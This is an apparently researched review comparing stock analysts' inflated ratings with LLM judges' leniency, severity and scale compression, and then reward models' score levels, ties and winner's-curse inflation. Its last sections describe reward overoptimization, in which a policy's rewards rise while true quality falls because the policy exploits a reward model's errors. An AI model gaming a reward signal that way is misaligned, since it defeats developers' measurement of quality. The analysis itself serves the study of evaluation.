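Malmendier and Shanthikumar separated the explanations by comparing each analyst's rating of a company with the same analyst's earnings forecast. Suppose other analysts rate a company between hold and buy and expect it to earn $2.00 a share. An analyst who sincerely thinks more highly of the company might publish a strong buy and forecast $2.10. One who wants to please the executives might also publish a strong buy but forecast $1.95, so that the company beats the forecast if it earns $2.00.

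The strategic explanation depends on ratings and earnings forecasts having different readers. Using records of trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that small investors followed ratings at face value, while large investors allowed for their inflation. After a new earnings forecast, large investors bought if the forecast had gone up and sold if it had gone down, while small investors tended to buy in both cases. A high rating therefore brings in small investors' orders and does the analyst little harm with large investors, who correct for it. An inflated forecast brings in no extra orders from small investors and could damage the analyst's reputation with large ones.

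The main sample contained ratings and forecasts for 2,484 companies from February 1994 to December 2002. For each company, Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured how far an analyst's rating and forecast were above or below the consensus. The analysts with the highest ratings should also have the highest forecasts if analysts differ mainly in how optimistic they really are, but may have the lowest forecasts if analysts differ mainly in how far they distort their ratings.

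Affiliated analysts fitted the strategic pattern. Their ratings were higher on average than other analysts' and their earnings forecasts were lower. Among affiliated analysts, those with the most favorable ratings made the most pessimistic forecasts, and this negative relation was statistically significant. Among unaffiliated analysts, the relation was slightly positive but not statistically significant. Affiliated analysts were also more likely than others to forecast too low in their last forecast before an announcement.

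In the 2007 version, affiliated analysts were also quicker to upgrade a company than to downgrade it, while other analysts showed no significant difference. Affiliated analysts tended to issue favorable ratings when the consensus was already very high and keep them as other analysts grew more negative, so some of their inflation came from leaving old ratings in place. They revised their earnings forecasts almost as quickly as other analysts, so they were hardly slower to notice news. But Ljungqvist and colleagues found little evidence that close client relationships delayed downgrades after bad news, which makes the evidence on timing less secure.

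A negative relation is hard to explain by sincere optimism, and the evidence gives little support to two other innocent explanations. The first is that affiliated analysts make lower forecasts because their bank has better information about the company, but their forecasts were typically no more accurate than those of unaffiliated analysts. The second is that an analyst expects a poor year followed by rapid growth, and so sincerely combines a low forecast with a buy recommendation. Affiliated and unaffiliated analysts did not differ significantly in their forecasts of long-term growth, so there is no sign that affiliated analysts as a group held this view, though individual analysts may have.

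The test can detect strategic ratings but cannot rule them out. An analyst might think a company deserves a buy, publish a strong buy to please its executives, and still make a forecast above the consensus because they view the company favorably. The relation between ratings and forecasts would then be positive even though the analyst had inflated the rating. For this reason, Malmendier and Shanthikumar conclude little from the result for unaffiliated analysts. When they instead measured each analyst's own gap between ratings and forecasts, they classed between 44% and 76% of unaffiliated analysts as strongly strategic, depending on the measure. Analysts with a large gap tended to keep it over time, which would be unlikely if the gaps were mostly due to chance.

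The test also doesn't identify which reward analysts were seeking. Pressure from bankers, the hope of commissions and a wish to stay on good terms with executives could each lead an analyst to combine a high rating with a low forecast. The sample ends in 2002, before the 2003 settlement changed how large American banks organized their research, so the results may not describe analysts today. The recent figures similarly show many buy ratings and forecasts that most companies beat, but they are totals for the whole market and can't show whether the analysts with the highest ratings also make the lowest forecasts.

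### Whether favorable ratings win banking business

If banks inflate ratings to attract clients, a favorable rating should improve a bank's chances of getting work. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm tested this directly. According to a summary by Ljungqvist and colleagues, favorably biased ratings did not make a company more likely to choose the bank to manage its later sales of shares or bonds. Clarke and colleagues (2004) reached a similar conclusion from changes in banks' market shares.

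This finding weakens one of the sincere explanations, that companies hire the banks whose analysts already admire them. If that were so, favorable ratings would predict which banks got the work, but they don't. The greater optimism of affiliated analysts therefore probably develops after the relationship begins or because of it.

It also complicates the strategic explanation, because banks seem to be paying for optimism that doesn't win them business. Favorable ratings may keep existing clients without winning new ones. Malmendier and Shanthikumar report that people in the business generally regard favorable ratings as an implicit condition of an existing underwriting contract. It may also be that every bank competing for a company's business rates it favorably, so none gains an advantage, but a bank that published a sell rating would lose its chance at the business. That penalty would be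 hard to measure because the data contain so few sell ratings. Banks may also have overestimated what ratings could achieve.

Concern for reputation seems to make analysts at some banks less optimistic. Ljungqvist and colleagues found that analysts gave less favorable ratings if they worked at banks with a large share of the underwriting market and loyal clients. These banks had the most business to protect, but they may have depended less on any one company and had more to lose if investors stopped trusting their research.

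### What a report contains besides the rating

An analyst's rating sums up a long report in one word from a five-grade scale, and the rest of the report can show how much the analyst believes it. For one of their measures, Malmendier and Shanthikumar calculated the rating implied by an analyst's forecasts of annual earnings and long-term growth, then compared it with the rating the analyst had published. An investor could do the same with a single report, without knowing anything about the bank's clients.

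An analyst's forecasting record also helps show whose ratings are worth following. Two studies cited by Malmendier and Shanthikumar, Ertimur, Sunder and Sunder (2007) and Loh and Mian (2006), found that analysts with more accurate earnings forecasts also made more profitable recommendations, at least for companies whose share prices depend on earnings. Brokerages appear to judge analysts by their forecasts too, so an analyst risks more by publishing a bad forecast than a bad rating. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (1999) found that forecast accuracy affected whether analysts left their jobs, while the returns on their recommendations did not.

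The text of an analyst's report contains information that the rating does not. Huang, Zang and Zheng (2014) used a computer program to classify sentences in more than 360,000 analyst reports as positive, negative or neutral. The tone of the text helped explain how share prices moved when a report came out, even after accounting for the report's rating, earnings forecast and price target. Investors reacted more strongly to negative text than to positive text. An analyst unwilling to publish a sell rating can still describe falling sales or a weak balance sheet in the text, but a reader who sees only the rating will miss this.

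## Whether LLM judges are lenient and use too little of the scale

LLM judges often score good and bad work too similarly, but they do not always score too high. In several studies most judges were lenient, while in a large audit of essay grading nearly all were harsh. Some models were lenient on one task and harsh on another. The evidence that judges commonly use too little of the scale is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are commonly lenient.

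### High scores for rejected answers

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve open models from 2024 and early 2025 score answers without a correct solution to compare them with. They drew 5,000 prompts from a public training set. Each prompt came with a "chosen" answer, which GPT-4 had preferred, and a "rejected" one. The models scored every answer ten times on a 1-to-5 scale and ten times on a 1-to-10 scale.

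On the longer scale, chosen answers often averaged above 8, and rejected answers averaged only slightly lower. Two of the larger judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8.

These averages do not prove leniency. A rejected answer is worse than its rival but may still be good, and people also give chatbot answers high scores. Two collections of human ratings that Girrbach and colleagues used elsewhere in the study averaged 3.49 and 3.81 out of 5, or 6.6 and 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Those ratings were for different answers, so the comparison is rough, but an average of 7 is not obviously too high.

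Ties are better evidence, because GPT-4 had found a difference between the answers in every pair. On a scale from 1 to 5, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) scored the chosen answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, equal in 42.5%, and lower in 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B (mid-2024) gave both answers the same score in 69% of pairs.

A longer scale reduced ties but did not always help the judge pick the chosen answer. On the scale from 1 to 10, Llama's ties fell to 27.1%, while its reversals rose to 11.7%. If a coin toss settled each tie, Llama would pick the chosen answer in about 71% of pairs on the short scale and 75% on the long one. InternLM2.5 would pick it in 51.4% and 51.2%, so it spread its scores over more numbers without separating the answers any better.

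The scores also changed from run to run. The steadiest judges repeated their most common score 70% to 80% of the time, while the least steady did so 40% to 50% of the time. When most scores lie between 7 and 9, a one-point change can create a tie or reverse the order of a pair.

### Reading the score from the model's probabilities

When a language model scores an answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a program then picks one. Suppose a judge assigns one answer a 10% probability of a 7, 60% of an 8 and 30% of a 9, and assigns another answer 30%, 60% and 10% for the same scores. If the program picks the most likely score, both answers get an 8, even though the probabilities favor the first.

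Girrbach and colleagues recover this difference by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

> weighted score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

The two answers then score 8.2 and 7.8. The method needs only one run and gives the same result each time. The researchers also tried two alternatives. In one, they asked the judge whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. In the other, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict quality from the numbers inside the model.

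The researchers compared these methods with ordinary scores from 1 to 10 on ten sets of paired answers, breaking ties at random. Weighted scores raised average accuracy from 74% to 80% for Microsoft's Phi-4, from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 and from 78% to 82% for Selene-1, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. The method failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge, because it did not follow the prompt. Probes worked better for Qwen3 and Prometheus, with accuracies of 78% for Qwen3 and 73% for Prometheus, compared with 66% for Prometheus's ordinary scores.

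Weighted scores also helped when the judge had to rank many answers. The researchers collected answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the judges' rankings with GPT-5 mini's. The rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1. GPT-5 mini is also an LLM judge, so these gains measure agreement with another model, not with people.

The method does less to correct the overall level of the scores. Where the researchers had individual ratings from people or GPT-4, the scores' correlation with those ratings hardly changed, going from 0.61 to 0.60 for Llama and from 0.63 to 0.64 for Selene-1. If a judge puts nearly all its probability on 8 and 9, the weighted score also lies between 8 and 9. Girrbach and colleagues point out that an evaluator can shift or stretch weighted scores without changing their order. But the evaluator needs trusted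 scores for comparison to know how far to shift them, and the probabilities don't supply those.

### Lenient judges of search results and Arabic answers

Comparing judges' scores with human scores tests leniency more directly. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, made this comparison on two standard collections for testing search engines. The human labels ranged from 0 (not relevant to the query) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The judges were four small open models from 2023 to 2025: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. They overrated 45% to 67% of the passages and underrated 5% to 12%. Their scores averaged 0.46 to 0.90 points above the human labels.

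The models often called irrelevant passages slightly or moderately relevant, but rarely gave them the top label. A passage that deserves a 0 can't be underrated, so even random errors on irrelevant passages raise the average rating. Compression would also raise the average in a collection with many irrelevant passages, because a judge that avoids the lowest label overrates all of them.

Yu and colleagues also asked the models to choose the more relevant of two passages, then repeated each comparison with the order reversed. The models changed their choice on 24% to 45% of the pairs, and on nearly a third of the pairs that combined a top passage with an irrelevant one. When they made the same choice both times, they were right in 85% to 93% of cases. They seldom chose the worse passage both times, so the main problem was that they failed to tell the two apart.

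Reading the probabilities would probably have helped little here. When the models labeled passages simply as relevant or not, they gave their wrong labels, like their right ones, an average probability of more than 95%, so a weighted score would have stayed close to the wrong label. When the researchers had another model shorten the passages without changing their meaning, the judges also tended to give them lower labels.

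*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) tested five much stronger judges, all from the first half of 2026. Three chatbots answered 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi language and culture, and native speakers graded the 302 answers. Four of the five judges gave higher scores on average than the native speakers: Grok 4.3 by 2.0 percentage points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.3, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.1 and Qwen3.7 Plus by 6.6. GPT-5.4's scores were 1.1 points lower on average. A judge's score for a single answer typically differed from the native speaker's by 10 to 13 points, so leniency explains only part of the judges' error.

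The rubric made leniency more likely. An answer gained points for including required facts and lost points for mistakes. The native speaker listed only the mistakes in that answer, and the judge then checked whether each one was there. The judge could raise the score by overlooking a listed mistake, but could not lower it by finding a new one. On the required facts, its errors could raise or lower the score.

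One question was about the nicknames Iraqis use for the 25,000-dinar and 10,000-dinar banknotes. An answer from Meta's Muse Spark earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26 points for six mistakes, so it scored −70%. A judge that missed one of the five-point mistakes would have scored this answer 13.5 percentage points too high.

The human scores are also uncertain. Only one native speaker graded each answer, and Abdoli and colleagues found that their Egyptian graders were more lenient than their Iraqi graders. The LLM judges did not all grade the same answers, because none graded a chatbot from its own company.

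Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, was lenient on a similar task. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports that its average scores for 1,238 answers were higher than the human annotator's on every criterion. It gave every answer by GPT-4o mini full marks for linguistic quality, so its scores on that criterion could not distinguish that model's better answers from its worse ones.

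### Severe judges of essays

The largest study with human scores found the opposite. Sunkavalli's audit, completed in August 2026, tested twelve judges on 2,377 student essays. All twelve graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and eleven also graded 1,400 English essays from four sets with different tasks. Each judge graded each essay three times with the same rubric. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the scores.

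The table shows how far each judge's average was from the human average. Negative numbers mean severity.

| Judge | Released | Portuguese essays (points out of 1,000) | English essays (% of the scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | +30 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | December 2025 | −23 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | −40 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | −55 | −16.0 |
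| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | −56 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | December 2024 | −63 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | −101 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | −127 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −137 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | −147 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | December 2024 | −148 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | −189 | −18.4 |

Only Llama 3.3 was lenient on the Portuguese essays, and all eleven judges, including Llama 3.3, were severe on all four English sets. The two trained people who graded each English essay differed by no more than 1% of the scale on average, so chance differences between human graders cannot explain gaps of 12% to 31%.

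The Portuguese scores are a weaker reference because they came from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the data don't include the graders' identities or number. A different reference would move all twelve figures up or down by the same amount, so it could change how many judges count as lenient but not the 219-point gap between the highest and the lowest.

The prompt may also have contributed to the severity. Sunkavalli limited each reply to about a hundred tokens (short pieces of text), too few for the judge to reason before giving a score. Rewording the rubric considerably changed how the judges ranked from lenient to severe in English, but hardly at all in Portuguese.

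On average, the judges overrated the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays by 62 points and underrated the strongest fifth by 216. Regression to the mean inflates these figures, so Sunkavalli treats them as upper limits on how much the judges compressed the scale. For the English essays, a check with two independent human graders removed this distortion. All eleven judges still compressed the scale on two of the four English sets. On a third set the compression disappeared, and on the fourth, a set of long narrative essays, the typical judge exaggerated the differences between weak and strong work.

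*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites two other studies in which LLMs graded essays severely. Kundu and Barbosa (2024) found that LLMs scored essays lower than human graders did, and Mathew and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs penalized minor errors that people gave little weight to.

*MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports compression together with some grade inflation. Gemma 3 12B (March 2025) scored 48 essays from 0 to 6 on separate qualities such as grammar and organization. Its scores clustered near the middle, while the human scores covered the whole scale. The test is small, and the researchers assigned the human scores for each quality themselves. The essays were published samples meant to explain an exam's scoring, so they probably varied more in quality than an ordinary class's work.

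### Ratings of executives, applicants and workers

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested how the information a judge receives affects its ratings. They used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini (August 2025), for three tasks with increasingly clear standards.

The model first rated the chief executives of S&P 500 companies on their 2024 performance, from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 60.6% of them a 3 and 36.8% a 4. Only 0.4% received a 2, and none received a 1. Like stock analysts, the model rarely used the bottom of the scale. But there is no agreed standard for an "outstanding" chief executive, so no one can show that these ratings are too high.

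Rilke and Sliwka then redefined the scale so that 5 meant the best fifth of these executives and 1 meant the worst fifth. About 20% now belonged in each category, and the correct average was 3. The model's average was 3.57, and it placed 0.2% of the executives in the worst fifth, so it was clearly lenient by the scale's own definition. Rating five executives in one prompt spread the scores more widely but also raised the average further.

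For the second task, GPT-5 mini wrote job applications at five levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model rated them without knowing the levels. When it rated them one at a time on the ordinary scale, its scores approximately followed this line:

> score = 1.54 + 0.73 × quality

Applications at the lowest level received about 2.3, those at the middle level about 3.7, and the best about 5. The model compressed the scale by overrating weak work. Rating five applications together lowered the average by about a quarter of a point. The finding that the model overrated weak work assumes that the applications had their intended quality, but a model asked to write a terrible application may write a mediocre one.

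GPT-5 mini was not lenient in the third task. Workers in an earlier experiment had each typed out text from 100 hard-to-read images. The model received a worker's result on ten of those images, along with the average and spread for all workers. When it sorted the workers into fifths, it put between 15.8% and 22.3% in each. On the ordinary scale it still gave 56.5% of the workers a 3, but its average rating was 3.02, almost exactly in the middle.

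The model also estimated each worker's result on all 100 images. These estimates approximately followed another line:

> estimate = 20.2 + 0.525 × result on ten images

A worker who got 90% of the ten images right received an estimate of about 67%. This was close to the best possible estimate, though it may look like compression, because someone who does very well on ten images has probably had some luck. The formula leaves a result unchanged only at 42.5%, the average for all workers. A judge with weak evidence should move its scores toward the average, so a narrow range of scores is not always a fault. Leniency results if the judge moves them toward an average that is too high. GPT-5 mini received the correct average for the workers but no average for the chief executives, which may explain why only the executives' ratings were inflated.

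In the same experiment, when people learned that their rating would determine a worker's bonus, they raised the rating by nearly 10 points out of 100. Giving GPT-5 mini the same information had no measurable effect on its ratings.

### The effect of scales and rubrics

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* whether the length of the scale affects how well LLM judges agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on all three. Three models dated from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Mistral 7B) and three from 2025 (Qwen3 32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2).

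The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one set is higher throughout or covers a narrower range. Agreement between the models' average scores and the students' was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale. These differences are small for 150 items, and the 0 to 10 scale did best on one of the six kinds of task, so the results only weakly support a general rule that judges should score from 0 to 5.

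The task affected agreement more. On the scale from 0 to 5, agreement was 0.905 for judging how similar two sentences were, 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for answers to open-ended questions. For summaries, the ordinary correlation was fairly high but the intraclass correlation was much lower. The models therefore put the summaries in roughly the right order, but their scores differed in level or spread, and these figures alone do not show which.

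The models also agreed with one another less than the students did on open-ended answers. Converting Li and colleagues' figures for the two panels to single raters gives agreement of about 0.43 among the students and 0.22 among the models. When the criteria are loose, much of a score's level therefore depends on which judge gave it.

Renumbering a scale can change a judge's average rating even when the number of points stays the same. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, judges rated texts for sentiment and toxicity on two seven-point scales, one numbered from 1 to 7 and the other from −3 to 3. For toxicity, the judge's average differed from the human average by more than 0.2 points in 20% of set-ups using the 1 to 7 scale and 73% of those using the −3 to 3 scale. For sentiment, the share was 3% or less on both scales. Negative numbers may have been harder for the judges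 to use for toxicity, which is an amount, than for sentiment, which can be negative or positive.

The form of the rubric affected scores in Sunkavalli's audit too. When the judges gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, some became more severe and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

A rubric made of yes-or-no items can also magnify a small bias. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if it passes every item. With ten items, a judge that wrongly fails one good item in twenty would reject about 40% of perfect answers. In a test sample, the GPT-5.4 judge passed 66.3% of the items, and a majority of experts passed 67.7%. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 1.3 items for every one it wrongly passed, compared with more than 3 for the Claude and Gemini judges.

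GPT-5.4 was slightly severe in both studies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the severe judges of legal research and lenient on the Arabic answers. The Arabic rubric listed mistakes that a judge could only confirm or miss, which may account for some of that reversal. A judge's severity on one task is therefore poor evidence of its severity on another.

### Judges from autumn 2026

Few studies have compared the newest models' scores with human scores. *EJAI* (2026) used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-6 Astra (autumn 2026), to check answers about data centers and environmental justice. On a sample that people also labeled, GPT-4o was more lenient than the human raters and Astra was stricter. GPT-4o marked every answer in the sample as covering the required points.

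Astra's strictness came mostly from one repeated disagreement. It rejected 18 claims that GPT-4o and at least one human rater had accepted, and both human raters had accepted 15 of them. Eleven of those 15 involved the same question about a claim's scope, which recurred in different versions of the test. A single change to the instructions might have removed most of the gap.

Astra ranks work about as well as experts do on at least one difficult task. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average, and the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. These correlations do not show whether Astra scored the ideas too high, too low or too close together.

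Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same developer. The newer model was more lenient in two pairs and stricter in three, so the results for GPT-4o and Astra don't establish that judges become stricter with each generation. The largest changes were a rise of 125 points between two Nova models and a fall of 133 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet.

### Why compression is the more general fault

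A judge that compresses the scale overrates weak work and underrates strong work, so compression alone can explain some of the conflicting results on leniency. It fits the search study, where the typical error was to call an irrelevant passage slightly relevant. It also fits the Portuguese essays, where the twelve judges were severe on the whole set but would have looked lenient if Sunkavalli had tested them only on the weakest fifth.

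The average quality of the work can't explain every case. Rilke and Sliwka spread their job applications over all five levels of quality, and GPT-5 mini still overrated them. Sunkavalli's judges were severe even on the English sets where they did not compress the scale. Some judges also rate higher than others overall, and the human ratings they are compared with can themselves be high or low. Narayanan found that a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap between its agreement with experts and with crowdworkers, so researchers still have to choose a suitable reference when they use a stronger model.

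Compression also has exceptions, such as the long narrative essays. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, the judge put a wider gap between raw and cleaned-up programs than the human rater did, mainly because it scored the weaker, raw programs below the human's average of 3. Some apparent compression also comes from noisy human scores, or from a judge's reasonable caution when it has little evidence.

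Judges compressed the scale or often gave tied scores in studies of chatbot answers, search results, job applications and essays. In one of these studies, all 18 models compressed their essay scores. Leniency was less consistent, and whether scores were too high or too low depended on the judge, the language and the rubric. Stock analysts' ratings are more predictable, since they nearly always lean toward "buy". An investor can reasonably treat an unfamiliar analyst's "buy" with some suspicion, but lowering every AI grade as a precaution would have made most of the judges in Sunkavalli's audit less accurate.

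## What an inflated score means for a reward model

A reward model trained only on comparisons cannot be lenient or severe, because its scores have no fixed level. The usual training method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

> chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

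The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to both changes nothing, and training favors no particular level. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because raters never compare answers to different prompts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore had to shift every reward model's scores before comparing them, so that the initial policy's answers averaged zero.

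Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect what the policy learns either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an idealized form of reinforcement learning that multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward), where β sets the strength of training, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant multiplies every result by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

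Compressing the scores, unlike adding a constant to all of them, changes the model's predictions. If a developer halves every score, a gap of 2 becomes a gap of 1, and the predicted chance that raters prefer the better answer falls from 88% to 73%. Records of actual preferences can show which figure is right. Comparisons can therefore determine the slope *b* in the earlier score equation, but not *a*.

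### Where the level of a reward matters

Some reward models learn from absolute ratings, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4. Their training penalizes the squared difference between the model's score and the human rating. Suppose people rated two answers 3 and 1, and the model predicts 4 and 2. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same result for both pairs because the gap between the scores is the same, but each prediction has a squared error of 1. Such a model can be lenient in the ordinary sense of scoring answers too high, and so can an LLM judge whose prompt defines the scale.

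The overall level of a reward model's scores matters once a developer sets a pass mark. Developers often use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping every answer that scores above some number. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, set a threshold for each of six reward models that kept 30% of the answers to half the prompts in a public collection. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the answers to the other half. On a second collection, the thresholds for five of the six models kept 46% to 60%. The second collection had different answers and different human raters, so some of the extra answers may have deserved to pass, but a developer who expected to keep 30% would have had a much larger set than planned.

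The level of the scores also matters when a developer picks the highest-scoring answers from many prompts at once. Suppose two answers to an easy question score 5 and 4, and two answers to a hard one score 3 and 2. The top two are both answers to the easy question. Adding 4 to both scores for the hard question makes its answers the top two, without changing the order of the answers to either question.

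Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether such differences between prompts carry information. They selected the top-scoring 30% of about 1,500 answers, which people had rated 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This preserved the order within every prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained only on comparisons. The score levels of these three models were therefore informative, although the Bradley–Terry formula does not require them to be.

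Developers can also train a model to get the level of its scores right. In a second experiment, one version of a small model had to match the average human rating for each prompt, while another learned only the rating gaps between answers. The gaps-only version ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the version trained to match the average selected answers that people had rated 0.118 points higher.

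### Compressed rewards and ties

Reinforcement learning relies on differences between rewards, so it slows down when they are small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if its scores for the policy's answers hardly vary. Many current methods divide rewards by their spread within each group of answers to one prompt, which undoes uniform compression of the scores. But division can't separate answers with the same score, so a group in which every answer earns the same reward gives the policy nothing to learn from.

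Reward models that output decimals rarely produce ties. *IdeaReward* (2026), which compared 21 scorers of research ideas, reports that LLM judges restricted to whole numbers often tied on more than 40% to 60% of pairs, while its own reward models tied on about 1% or fewer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), LLM judges supplied the rewards for training on medical and science questions. Depending on the judge and the grading method, 26% to 64% of answer pairs tied, and in 3% to 34% of groups of answers, every answer earned the same reward.

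Part of the problem comes from scoring each answer alone. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *GRRM* that LLM judges often gave the maximum score to translations of clearly different quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 56% of pairs correctly when it scored translations one at a time and 70% when it saw all the candidates together. Random guessing would have ordered 40% correctly, rather than 50%, because a few pairs were true ties and a guess could also be a tie.

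A stronger judge does not necessarily produce fewer ties. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), the stronger of two judges was more accurate at ranking situations but less accurate at scoring them. It gave so many 0s and 9s that half the pairs tied, compared with only 2.7% when it ranked them. The ties came from scores crowding at both ends of the scale, not from a narrow range.

An LLM judge can also be better at recognizing which prompts have good answers than at telling which answer to a prompt is best. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, GPT-5's score rose by only 0.18 points for each one-point rise in the reference score. Training that compares answers to the same prompt depends on the judge's weaker ability, which is telling those answers apart.

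### The highest of sixteen scores

The highest of several scores tends to be inflated even when the rater isn't lenient. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers of equal quality, and a reward model scores each with a random, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest exceeds the true quality by an average of about 1.77 points, according to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026). For four answers, the average excess is 1.03 points.

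If the reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, the same result applies to the top answer's lead over the average answer. The top answer leads by 1.77 points even though it is no better than the average.

Answers usually do differ in quality. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the error, the standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41. The top score is then 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50, above the average. The real share of that lead is

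> variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the two variances are equal, so half the lead is real and half is error. The table gives the average result for other cases, each with 16 answers.

| Standard deviation of quality | Standard deviation of error | Lead of the top score | Real part | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
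| 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The least accurate scorer produces the highest top score. Among the three cases where quality varies, it also produces the smallest real gain. A developer who compared reward models by the scores of the answers they select would therefore choose the worst one.

Severe judges are also subject to this effect. If a judge took a point off every answer, its highest score among 16 equally good answers would still be 0.77 points too high. The severe essay judges in Sunkavalli's audit could therefore still overrate selected essays.

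Hu and Tang measured this inflation in a related setting. They had Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions each round and keep the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. After many rounds, the score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, Hu and Tang's model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and they observed 9.1, although the prediction was several points off for individual tasks.

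A longer test reduces this kind of error because chance errors on separate questions average out. Scoring the same answer again with a reward model doesn't help in the same way, because the model gives it the same score every time, even if that score is too high.

The selection effect closely resembles the one among analysts who cover mainly the companies they overrate. In both cases, scores that could be right on average without selection become inflated by it, even if nobody has a motive to inflate them. The difference is that analysts choose which companies to rate, while a developer or a training algorithm chooses among answers that the model has already rated.

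The comparison with stock analysts fails once the policy starts to adapt. An analyst chooses from existing companies, whereas a policy writes new answers after every update, and these increasingly resemble the ones that scored well before. If the reward model overrated earlier answers because of their length or confident tone, it will probably overrate the new ones for the same reason. Companies also adapt to analysts, for instance by guiding forecasts down before an earnings announcement, but they can't rebuild their business thousands of times to fit one analyst's errors, as a policy can revise its answers to fit a reward model's.

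### How rewards rise while quality falls

Random errors make selection less effective, but they don't make the selected answers worse than average. In the table, the real part of the lead is never negative. More generally, Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, true quality must keep rising with the reward. A constant error can't cause a decline either, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, because it doesn't change which answer wins. Quality falls only if the answers with the highest rewards are unusually bad.

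*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model overrates a rare answer. A policy produces one of three answers. The first has a true quality of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, and the second has a quality of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. Each appears 49% of the time. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of 0.4, but an irrelevant feature raises its reward to 0.64, the highest of the three. The reward model orders the two common answers correctly, so a test on ordinary answers would rarely reveal the fault.

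Suppose a developer draws several answers from this policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The averages are then:

| Answers drawn | Reward of the chosen answer | True quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

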